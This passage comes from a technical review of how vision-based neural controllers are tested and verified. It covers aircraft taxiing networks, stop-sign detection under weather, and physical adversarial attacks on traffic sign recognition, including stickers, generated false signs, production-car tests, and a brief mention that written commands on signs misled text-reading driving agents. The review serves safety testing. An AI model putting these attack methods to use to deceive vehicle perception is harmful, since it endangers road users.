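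Random testing was enough to find failures in this case. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs.

### Early light, an intersection and a shadow

To find out why, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness score against each parameter. Time of day had a strong effect. Nearly all late-morning runs passed, but TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light.

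The starting position along the runway made little difference, except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered far off the runway. The airport map shows that another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and in the camera images this intersection obscured both the centreline and the edge markings. About 7.5% of the random runs started in this stretch, so the intersection may account for a large share of the 9.1% that left the runway.

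The effect of clouds was harder to explain because it depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Bright light alone could not be the problem, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The testers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, though it was much fainter under clouds.

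They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, clearing the sky and varying only the time of day, with a Halton sequence to spread the times evenly. They ran the test once with normal rendering and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with normal rendering, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Since nothing else differed between the two runs at each time, the shadow must have caused the fluctuations, at least from that starting position.

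The shadow appeared in the tests without being a parameter itself, because the testers varied time of day and cloud cover, which determine it. A person then spotted it in the images. The tyre mark did have its own parameters but turned out not to matter. The testers could find the failure without predicting it, as long as they varied the conditions that produce it.

They also had to find which part of the system was at fault, a step called fault localisation. They reran the failing cases with the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator in place of the network's estimates. This is the same method as replacing the classifier in an emergency brake with one that is always right. The aircraft now met the requirement every time, so the controller was adequate and the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

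### What retraining fixed

The testers then retrained the network on new images from the same Scenic program, keeping the training set the same size. They tried one set from random settings, one from Halton points, and one with half its images from around the intersection and 35% from the first 400 metres of the runway, another weak spot.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
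|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random settings | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton points | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the general scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Choosing settings with Halton points instead of at random barely changed the share of successful runs, but far fewer runs left the runway. The team doesn't report training several networks with each method, so part of that drop may be due to chance in training.

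After the weighted training, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. The network also did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to the training set could even lower the success rate. Starting from the network with 82% success, the testers added 20% more images and trained further. Adding general images raised the figure to 85%, adding images from a search algorithm that focused on failures left it at 82%, and adding images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%.

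That search algorithm used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly raises the probability of choosing test conditions like those that produced low scores. After about 1,200 runs, it put 95% of its starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, so it found the weak stretch without a person reading a graph. But the testers could not tell from this which training images would repair the network.

A network whose input shows only the next stretch of tarmac may also lack information it needs at an intersection. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet estimates only the offset from the centreline, not where the aircraft is on the airport. A system that tracked the aircraft's position could predict when it would reach the intersection and ignore the camera image for a few seconds. The paper still describes autonomous taxiing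 as unsolved.

Even the best retrained version failed in 14% of runs. The testers generated its training and test scenes for the same simulated runway, so the improvement is no evidence that retraining would help at other airports or with real cameras.

### Bright and dark images in Boeing's data

Lighting also mattered in a separate set of images from Boeing. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied a 24-layer TaxiNet that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. On 11,108 of Boeing's images, its average error was 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. These averages don't show whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway, because errors that alternate between left and right may cancel out, while smaller errors in one direction can add up.

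To estimate the effect on the aircraft, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They sorted positions and headings into a few classes and counted how often the network assigned images from each true class to each estimated class. For example, it correctly recognised heading class 0 in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%) and mistook it for class 1 in 30.4%. A program can then use the table to calculate the aircraft's progress. At each step, the table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller responds to that estimate, and the aircraft moves to a new class. The program finds the chance of leaving the taxiway, defined in this study as straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that do so.

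In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much this result depends on which images go into the table. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark. TaxiNet chose the right heading class for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting straight and centred.

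| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images in one table | 30.7% |

Putting all the images into one table amounts to assuming that the light changes randomly at every step. The result is ten times the correct figure for a bright runway and slightly more than half the correct figure for a dark one.

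Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact percentages literally, because their model of the aircraft is simplified. They also draw a new error from the tables at every step, although a network that misreads a shadow in one image will probably misread it in the next. Separating bright from dark images accounts for some of this persistence. But an expert has to name the conditions, and a single table for bright images would still mix those with and without a shadow in view.

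Error tables can also help while a vehicle is operating. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use TaxiNet's error data to design a "shield", which blocks a steering action unless it is likely to be safe given the estimates so far. Because the error rates come from a limited number of images, the shield allows for a range around each rate. Its safety guarantee holds only if the true rates in service lie within those ranges. The guarantee also weakens with every step. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 82%.

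### Adaptive stress testing on a much smaller network

Random weather and light made Boeing's TaxiNet fail often, but the network tested in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) passed its ordinary tests, so the researchers needed a different way to look for failures. The network has only 32 hidden units and reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. To make these images, the software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divides the rest of the camera image into 128 blocks, and averages the brightest pixels in each block, which keeps thin painted lines visible. It then adjusts each image to an average brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

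The runway-following network was tested in 400 X-Plane simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline, at times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, it was never more than 1.015 metres from the centreline or more than 2 degrees off course. By the usual calculation for random tests, 400 runs without a failure make it unlikely that more than about 0.75% of such runs would fail. This estimate does not cover the early morning, which the tests left out.

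Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Testers have also applied it to lidar. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the program controls the disturbances instead of the aircraft. If $p(a_i)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance at step $i$, the aim is to maximise the product of all the $p(a_i)$ in a run that ends in failure. The reward for each step is

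$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the aircraft has left the taxiway,} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run is still going,} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run has ended without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so a less likely disturbance gets a larger penalty at each step. $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure when it ended. Julian and colleagues made $\alpha$ and $\beta$ very large, so the search looks first for any failure and then for a more likely one.

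A disturbance to one image consists of 128 numbers, one for each pixel, and the search has to choose a new disturbance every second. That is too many possibilities for trial and error, so the team used Marabou for part of the search. Marabou is a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a given range. If no pixel may change by more than $\delta$, Marabou either finds an image change that raises the steering output by at least $\epsilon$ or proves that none exists. The software tests ten values of $\epsilon$ at once and then narrows the range to find the disturbance that steers the aircraft as far as possible to one side. The search then has to choose only the direction and the size $\delta$, one number instead of 128.

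In its simplest version, the search could choose only the strongest push to the left or to the right. It started near the centre of the taxiway and counted a failure when the aircraft was more than 10 metres from the centreline.

| Largest change to a pixel | Seconds until the aircraft left the taxiway | Log-likelihood of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | it stayed on | – |
| 0.027 | it stayed on | – |
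| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. At 0.040, pushing in the same direction every time was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 that failed, but the search found a less obvious sequence in which the aircraft first turned right and then swung sharply left off the taxiway. With more disturbance sizes to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. Testing single images would not have revealed either manoeuvre, because each depends on where the earlier disturbances have taken the aircraft.

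As a baseline, the team replaced Marabou with a random search that took about as long. It tried 5,000 random disturbances per image and used the one that changed the steering most. Even with pixel changes of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. Most random changes cancel out, as they do in larger images. If all 128 pixels mattered equally and each disturbance moved every pixel up or down by the full amount, the best of 5,000 would have only about a third of the effect of the worst possible disturbance. The baseline shows that Marabou is better than random search at choosing pixel changes, but it does not compare the method with random tests of weather or light.

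Julian and colleagues calculate the likelihood of a change, $p(a)$, from a bell curve centred on zero, using only the size of the largest pixel change. Their published figures match a standard deviation of 0.01, so the failure at 0.028 needs a change of 2.8 standard deviations at 26 steps in a row. The formula also leaves out the particular pattern in which the pixels have to change, which random camera noise would practically never produce. In the table, the failure at 0.040 counts as more likely than the one at 0.028 because it takes fewer steps. These likelihoods rank failures within the model but don't indicate how often an aircraft would leave a real taxiway.

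The search led to a cause that people could understand. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway until they were hard to see, and had much more effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check this, the team replayed the disturbance strategy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when its path crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. With the edge lines dimmed and no dash nearby, little in an image of 128 pixels indicated the aircraft's position. Worn paint might have a similar effect, although the team did not test that.

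### Proving that a starting position is safe

The search's failure at 0.027 did not prove that the aircraft was safe at that level, since another sequence or starting point might have worked. A proof has to cover every sequence. Reachability analysis can provide one by calculating all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting points, or all the starting points from which it can reach a given state.

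Verification requires a mathematical description of what the camera might record, and nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second network. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway to produce an image from four numbers: the cross-track error, the heading error, and two "latent" numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They joined this generator to the small network from Julian and colleagues' experiment. The combined network takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can cover all their values.

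The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering commands the network could give for any image from the generator. The researchers used these limits and the equations of motion to work out every cell the aircraft might enter next. A starting cell is safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

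The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway if it started anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge pointing outwards, where it probably had no time to turn. If the aircraft started within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction, it was certain to reach a narrow band around the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

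The proof is compatible with the earlier result, in which the same small network steered the aircraft off the taxiway. The two tests used different steering rules and, more fundamentally, different images. The proof covers every image the generator can make, and the generator was trained on undisturbed images. The search used images with worst-case pixel changes, which the proof does not cover.

The proof also does not cover other times of day or kinds of weather, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. They had to narrow the range of the latent numbers because the generator produced visibly flawed images at the extremes. To measure what the generator might be missing, they calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This check cannot reveal a condition, such as an intersection, that appears in none of the 10,000 training images.

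An inconclusive cell may still be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go next. It pairs the largest heading error in a cell with the weakest correction found anywhere in that cell, although the controller corrects large heading errors more strongly. It also rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both overestimates by tracking which steering command belongs to which state and by analysing two steps at a time. This shrank the calculated band where the aircraft ends up from 661 cells to 240, with no change in the aircraft's behaviour.

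More recent work has focused on improving the generators. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose latent numbers represent physical quantities such as lighting, so readers can tell which conditions a proof covers. It has almost the same number of parameters as the generator that Katz and colleagues verified, but reduced the average pixel error on new taxiing images from 0.0407 to 0.0320. The guarantees still apply only to the generator's images, which have no formal connection to those from a real camera.

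Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof, but they did apply their method to an emergency brake. Using random simulation, Cai and colleagues had found failures in 3,463 of 10,000 starting cells, but could not determine whether 3,868 others were safe. The new method resolved all of those, using about 1,030 hours of graphics processor time, and found a failure in only one. Random simulation had therefore already found nearly every failing cell in this system, and the main benefit of the proof was to show that the other cells were safe.

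The taxiing task is still used to test verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the combined generator and controller as a benchmark. Competitors have to prove that a simpler model, made of linear pieces, stays within a stated distance of the network's output. Such a proof would concern only the network's output, so it would not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

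### Mapping the starts that lead off the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, kept X-Plane's images and gave up the guarantee. Their network reads full colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They placed a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the cross-track error, the heading and a 150-metre stretch of the runway. At each point, they rendered one image and recorded how the aircraft would steer. They then calculated

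$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \big(10 - |p(\tau)|\big),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the cross-track error at time $\tau$ after a start in state $x$. This is the smallest distance to the edge of the runway during the run. If it is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway, and all such starts together form the backward reachable tube.

The calculation is fast because many paths pass through the same states, so the program can reuse the result from one grid point for every start that leads there. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days. The tube is an approximation because the program has to estimate the steering between grid points, which are 1.5 metres apart along the runway.

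They also calculated the tube for a network that always estimates the state correctly. If a starting state leads to failure even with that network, the failure isn't caused by the real network's errors. The other failures occurred mostly near the edges of the runway with the aircraft pointing outwards, where little of the runway was in the camera's view. More of them were to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so less of the runway is in view from that side.

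In the morning, the tube was unusually large for starts 110 metres along the runway. Images from one failing run showed that the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded from the same start at 9 pm, because the marking was too dark to see. They confirmed this by blending the morning's marking into the night image at varying strengths, and the network's position error fell as the marking became dimmer.

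Darkness helped in some cases, but not from starts near the left edge 190 metres along the runway. From there, the aircraft taxied successfully in the morning but left the runway at night, when the network could not detect the centreline properly.

It took an average of 145 random runs to produce one example of the marking failure, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. Chakraborty and Bansal argue from this that random tests would have struggled to expose the failure, but a test of 4,000 random runs would contain around 28 examples. It is harder to recognise that these examples share a cause when they are scattered among many other failures. The map helps with this because failures with the same cause tend to lie together on it.

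The map's main limitation is the number of parameters it can cover. Each setting of a condition outside the grid, such as the time of day or the weather, needs a separate map. Mapping ten times of day would take nearly three days, and mapping each of them with all six cloud types in Fremont and colleagues' tests would take more than two weeks.

### Why the results do not rank the methods

All four of the main studies used X-Plane and a camera on the right wing, but they differed in almost everything else.

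| Study | Network | Conditions varied | Distance from centreline that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Boeing's TaxiNet | Start, clouds, rain, daytime hours | more than 1.5 m after 10 seconds |
| Julian and colleagues | 32 units, 8 × 16 grey pixels | Worst-case pixel changes | more than 10 m |
| Katz and colleagues | The same, with different steering | Start, generated images of one stretch | more than 10 m |
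| Chakraborty and Bansal | Reads 360 × 200 colour images | Start, morning or night | 10 m or more |

TaxiNet failed 45% of its random runs, while the small network passed all 400 of its own. These results can't be used to rank the networks, because the small network's tests began at 9 am, started closer to the centreline and did not include an intersection. They also don't show whether adaptive stress testing finds more failures than random sampling of weather and light, because nobody applied both methods to the same network. It is also unknown whether TaxiNet would go off course between centreline dashes, or whether the small network could handle a runway crossing.

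The causes of failure also differ between networks. Tyre marks had almost no effect on Boeing's network, while a painted marking caused Chakraborty and Bansal's network to steer off the runway. Both findings can be correct because the marks looked different and the networks were trained on different images. A tester who left surface markings out of later tests because of the first result could have missed the failure in the second network.

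The obvious way to compare the methods directly is to run them all on the small network. X-Plane can produce its images at any hour and in any weather, so testers could repeat both the random runs and the reachability map on it. Using Boeing's much larger network would be harder, because exact verification of the kind Marabou performs generally works only for networks of modest size. Julian and colleagues kept their network small partly so that Marabou could analyse it quickly. On Boeing's, testers would probably have to replace Marabou with a gradient attack and give up the proof that no stronger disturbance exists.

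## Stop signs in glare, in fog and under deliberate alteration

Expert checklists include low sun, fog and partly hidden objects, but they don't specify how much of each a detector can tolerate, or what happens when several occur together. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST (2026) used grid search to examine both questions for one object, the stop sign. They drove a simulated car in CARLA straight towards the sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h).

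### Seeing the sign in time

A detection is useful only if the car still has room to stop. At a speed of $s$ km/h, with a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient $f$ between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}.$$

The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. With a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$), the total is about 26 metres. The team set the limit at 25.55 metres.

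The team ran two versions of YOLO and three transformer-based detectors on the camera images. Each detector gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 that a stop sign is present. The team set scores below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores. They considered perception acceptable if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign and then stayed at or above that level.

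This measure is lenient in rain because the team kept the dry-road limit in every simulation, but on wet asphalt with $f = 0.25$ the same car needs about 51 metres to stop. The average can also hide disagreement between detectors. An average of 0.40 could mean that two had full confidence and three detected nothing. The test was not closed-loop, since the car kept the same speed whatever the detectors reported.

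The first set of experiments varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's compass direction and its height, with three values for each. It combined these with four scenes, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios: a sign in full view, a sign slightly hidden by an ambulance, a sign hidden more by an ambulance, and a sign with a fire truck behind it camouflaging it. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles, such as trees and bushes. It also included signs altered with graffiti or printed patches taken from earlier research. The team did not adapt these alterations to the detectors' responses, so both sets are parameter sweeps.

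Many of the scenarios passed. Fog and the sun's height had the greatest effect of the weather parameters. The table shows some of the failed runs.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence was finally high |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance hides part of the sign, clear day | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud and rain | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, night with cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |
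| Tree hides part of the sign, heaviest rain, 57% fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear sky, sun at 75 degrees | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear sky, sun at −10 degrees | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, 71% fog, sun at 10 degrees | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

### An altered sign under two suns

In the run with the sun at 75 degrees, the light was good and only the sign's contrast, texture and colour had changed. Average confidence was about 0.65 while the car was more than 34 metres away. It fell to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, rose to about 0.7 at 22.55 metres and fell to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. With the sun at −10 degrees, confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.20, rose to 0.82 at 19.55 metres and fell to 0.40 three metres later. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers those three metres in less than a quarter of a second. A controller that braked only while confidence was above 0.75 might start to brake and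 then release the brakes.

The two runs don't support the conclusion Vassilev and colleagues draw from the second, that even small changes in the sun's height can have a profound effect. The sun's height differed by 85 degrees, yet confidence at the stopping distance was the same, so the alteration alone was enough to cause the failure. They also attribute the second run's result to glare, but a sun at −10 degrees is below the horizon, and the same setting represents night elsewhere in the study. To test for sensitivity to small changes, they would have to move the sun a few degrees at a time and keep everything else fixed, but neighbouring sun heights in the first set were 33 degrees apart.

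### Fog, and whether the combinations were predictable

The failures with the ambulance in rain, fog or darkness were largely predictable, because the ambulance alone reduced confidence at the stopping distance to about zero on a clear day. The added conditions delayed reliable detection by only another metre or two.

The altered sign in fog is harder to judge. If two conditions A and B act independently, each should lower the score by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The departure from this is the interaction,

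$$I = \mu_{AB} - \mu_A - \mu_B + \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average confidence with neither condition, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the scores with one of them, and $\mu_{AB}$ is the score with both. Suppose an ordinary sign in clear weather scores 0.90. The altered sign scored 0.40 in clear weather and 0.02 in fog with a low sun. If an ordinary sign in the same fog and light scored 0.52, the interaction would be zero, and a tester could have predicted the combined result. If it scored 0.80, the interaction would be −0.28, meaning that the two conditions together did more harm than their separate effects suggest. If it scored 0.02, the fog and low sun would account for the whole failure.

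Vassilev and colleagues don't report the score for an ordinary sign in that fog. In the run with the tree, the sun was at the same height, the fog was only somewhat thinner (57% instead of 71%) and the rain was as heavy as the simulator allows, yet the detectors scored 0.70. Either confidence drops steeply between those two fog levels, or the alteration made the sign much more vulnerable to fog. A run with an ordinary sign in 71% fog would help to separate these explanations.

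The grid's size limited how finely the team could divide each parameter. They suggest random sampling or a search that starts from the scenarios with the worst results.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, confidence was high from 28 to 12 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. In that run the detectors agreed closely, so a monitor that checked only for disagreement between them would have raised no alarm.

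### Stickers that work from a moving car

The altered signs in these tests build on work that began in 2017. Until then, most adversarial attacks changed the pixels of a digital image. An attacker on the street can change only the sign, and the camera's distance and angle to it change as the car approaches. A pattern that fools a model from one spot may fail a metre further on. Changes too faint for the camera to record have no effect, and printers reproduce some colours badly.

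Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with the changing view by optimising one pattern over many views at once. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f(x + T_x(\delta)),\, y^*\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a view of the sign drawn from photographs and simulated variations, $T_x$ adjusts the pattern to fit that view, $f$ is the classifier, and $y^*$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Averaging over views favours patterns that work from many positions over those that work perfectly from one.

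Black and white stickers resembling graffiti caused a classifier to misidentify a stop sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier received small images that showed little except the sign. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping each image tightly to the sign and resizing it had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to overcome. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so a pattern has to work even when off-centre. Eykholt's group soon extended the attack to a version of YOLO.

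Fooling a detector may not change what the car does. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*, point out that when a car starts to swerve, its view of the road changes and it usually corrects itself. They searched for rectangles that would steer a car off its path when painted on a simulated road. An earlier method had needed about 1,000 simulated drives for each pattern. Yang and colleagues recorded four slightly different drives, pasted the rectangles into the video with a differentiable function, and used gradients to adjust them. This found stronger patterns with far fewer drives. Gradients had done badly on image rotations, which also have few parameters, but they worked here with between 4 and 35, so a small number of parameters doesn't always defeat them.

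Lighting also affects whether an attack works. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested patches on a simulated road against a complete driving agent. A patch adjusted to the scene's lighting made the car stop, but neither the same kind of patch without the adjustment nor random noise did. Other attackers have used plausible shadows instead of printed patterns.

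### Tests on production cars

Nearly all of this research attacked models that anyone can download. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, released in 2024 and presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs; one did both. The team rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one by Eykholt's group. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed each pattern on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars.

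The team tested 30 combinations, made up of five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two public detectors, and drove past each altered sign three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against the stop sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, stressed in its announcement that stickers can trick sign recognition, although most of the combinations failed.

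The team found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it, which may explain many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must fool the detector at every moment of the approach, while one who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once.

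If the approach contains $m$ moments at which the car could memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and making a false one appear works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to the published attacks, using the detectors the attacks were designed for. The attack by Eykholt's group succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. It worked in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, where the car would have seen the sign and remembered it.

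Memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, since the only car that was fooled had memory and the car without it was never fooled. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor. Their formula also treats the moments as independent. If a sticker tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding the sign is easier than the formula suggests.

The low test speed may also have affected the results. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, which gave each car a long time to detect the sign. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign that is visible for the last 30 metres, and an attack works 80% of the time at each moment, then by the formula the attack would hide the sign on 5% of approaches at 5 miles per hour but on 61% at 30. The team also tested each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time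 would fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests show that these attacks are unreliable across cars, but they probably understate the success rate at road speed.

Requiring repeated detections can have a similar effect to memory. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026) begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive, so an attack that hides the sign in most frames can still fail. But at higher speeds the sign appears in fewer frames, and one of the defences the study tests has less time to work.

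### False signs that cars remember

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors read as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past printed posters, ten times for each placement. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The team cleared each car's memory between runs so that a sign remembered from one run could not count as a success in the next.

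Of 121 participants, 21% took the generated image for a real sign, while 90% recognised an ordinary one. The test on the cars recorded only what appeared on the display, so it doesn't show that either car would have braked. It also did not include stop signs, which one of the cars could not recognise. In simulation, generated stop signs made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. The generated signs worked better because detectors recognised them from much further away.

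In outdoor tests with a public detector, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. The false speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in both conditions.

Newer driving agents can read text, so an attacker can also mislead them with written commands, without any disguised pattern. According to heise's *Manipulated Road Signs*, signs with commands such as "Proceed" misled simulated cars in about 82% of cases.

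### Whether attackers would bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences against adversarial attacks studies a situation that no real attacker faces, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need an altered image that people cannot distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

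Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker could also leave the sign alone and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Training a model to resist small changes to its input often increases its ordinary mistakes, which makes this easier.

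Gilmer and colleagues also showed that such training can give very little protection. They tested the best defended digit classifier of the time, by Mądry and colleagues, and reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only the background of each image, which left the digit legible. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

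Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that security depends less on how much of the input space the errors fill than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and whether it works on other models. The fast gradient sign method produces errors that fill none of that space, so random testing would never find them, but an attacker can generate them directly. He also defends studying small changes as basic research that can reveal shortcomings in how networks work. On this view, an attack measures the worst case, and the changes it makes show which features the model relies on.

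Gilmer and colleagues' argument describes threats to road signs well. Even Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were plainly visible, and most such attacks failed on production cars. In the NIST simulations, a parked ambulance reduced confidence at the stopping distance to about zero in clear weather, while the altered sign left it at 0.40. The false signs are a stronger reason to take attacks seriously, because they worked on real cars and most people did not recognise them as signs. But in this kind of attack the attacker may present anything that doesn't look suspicious, which Gilmer and colleagues considered more realistic than making small changes to an existing image.

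The stop sign studies support using attacks to measure a model's weaknesses only when the tester has access to the model. Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack cover the whole sign to find the regions where the classifier was most sensitive, then placed the stickers there. Wang and colleagues' results likewise show the distances at which a detector is weakest. An engineer could use either finding to choose new training images, although neither study tested whether doing so would also reduce errors on ordinary worn or dirty signs.

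A failed attack on a closed system is much weaker evidence, because an attacker with access to the software might have found patterns that worked. The 28 failures on production cars show only that those patterns did not transfer. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested its altered signs as prints on A4 paper, far smaller than real signs, so its success rates are also weak evidence of how the attack would work on a full-sized sign seen from an approaching car. A manufacturer can avoid both problems by attacking its own model with full access, printing the resulting patterns at full size and driving past them at normal speed on a closed track.

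## Lidar in bad weather and road maps in shadow: searching for likely failures

Weather produces some patterns of rain and shadow far more often than others, whereas an attacker can put any printable pattern on a stop sign. A tester who wants to know which failures to expect on an ordinary wet day therefore needs a search that accounts for how likely each pattern is.

### Why an unrestricted search returns nonsense

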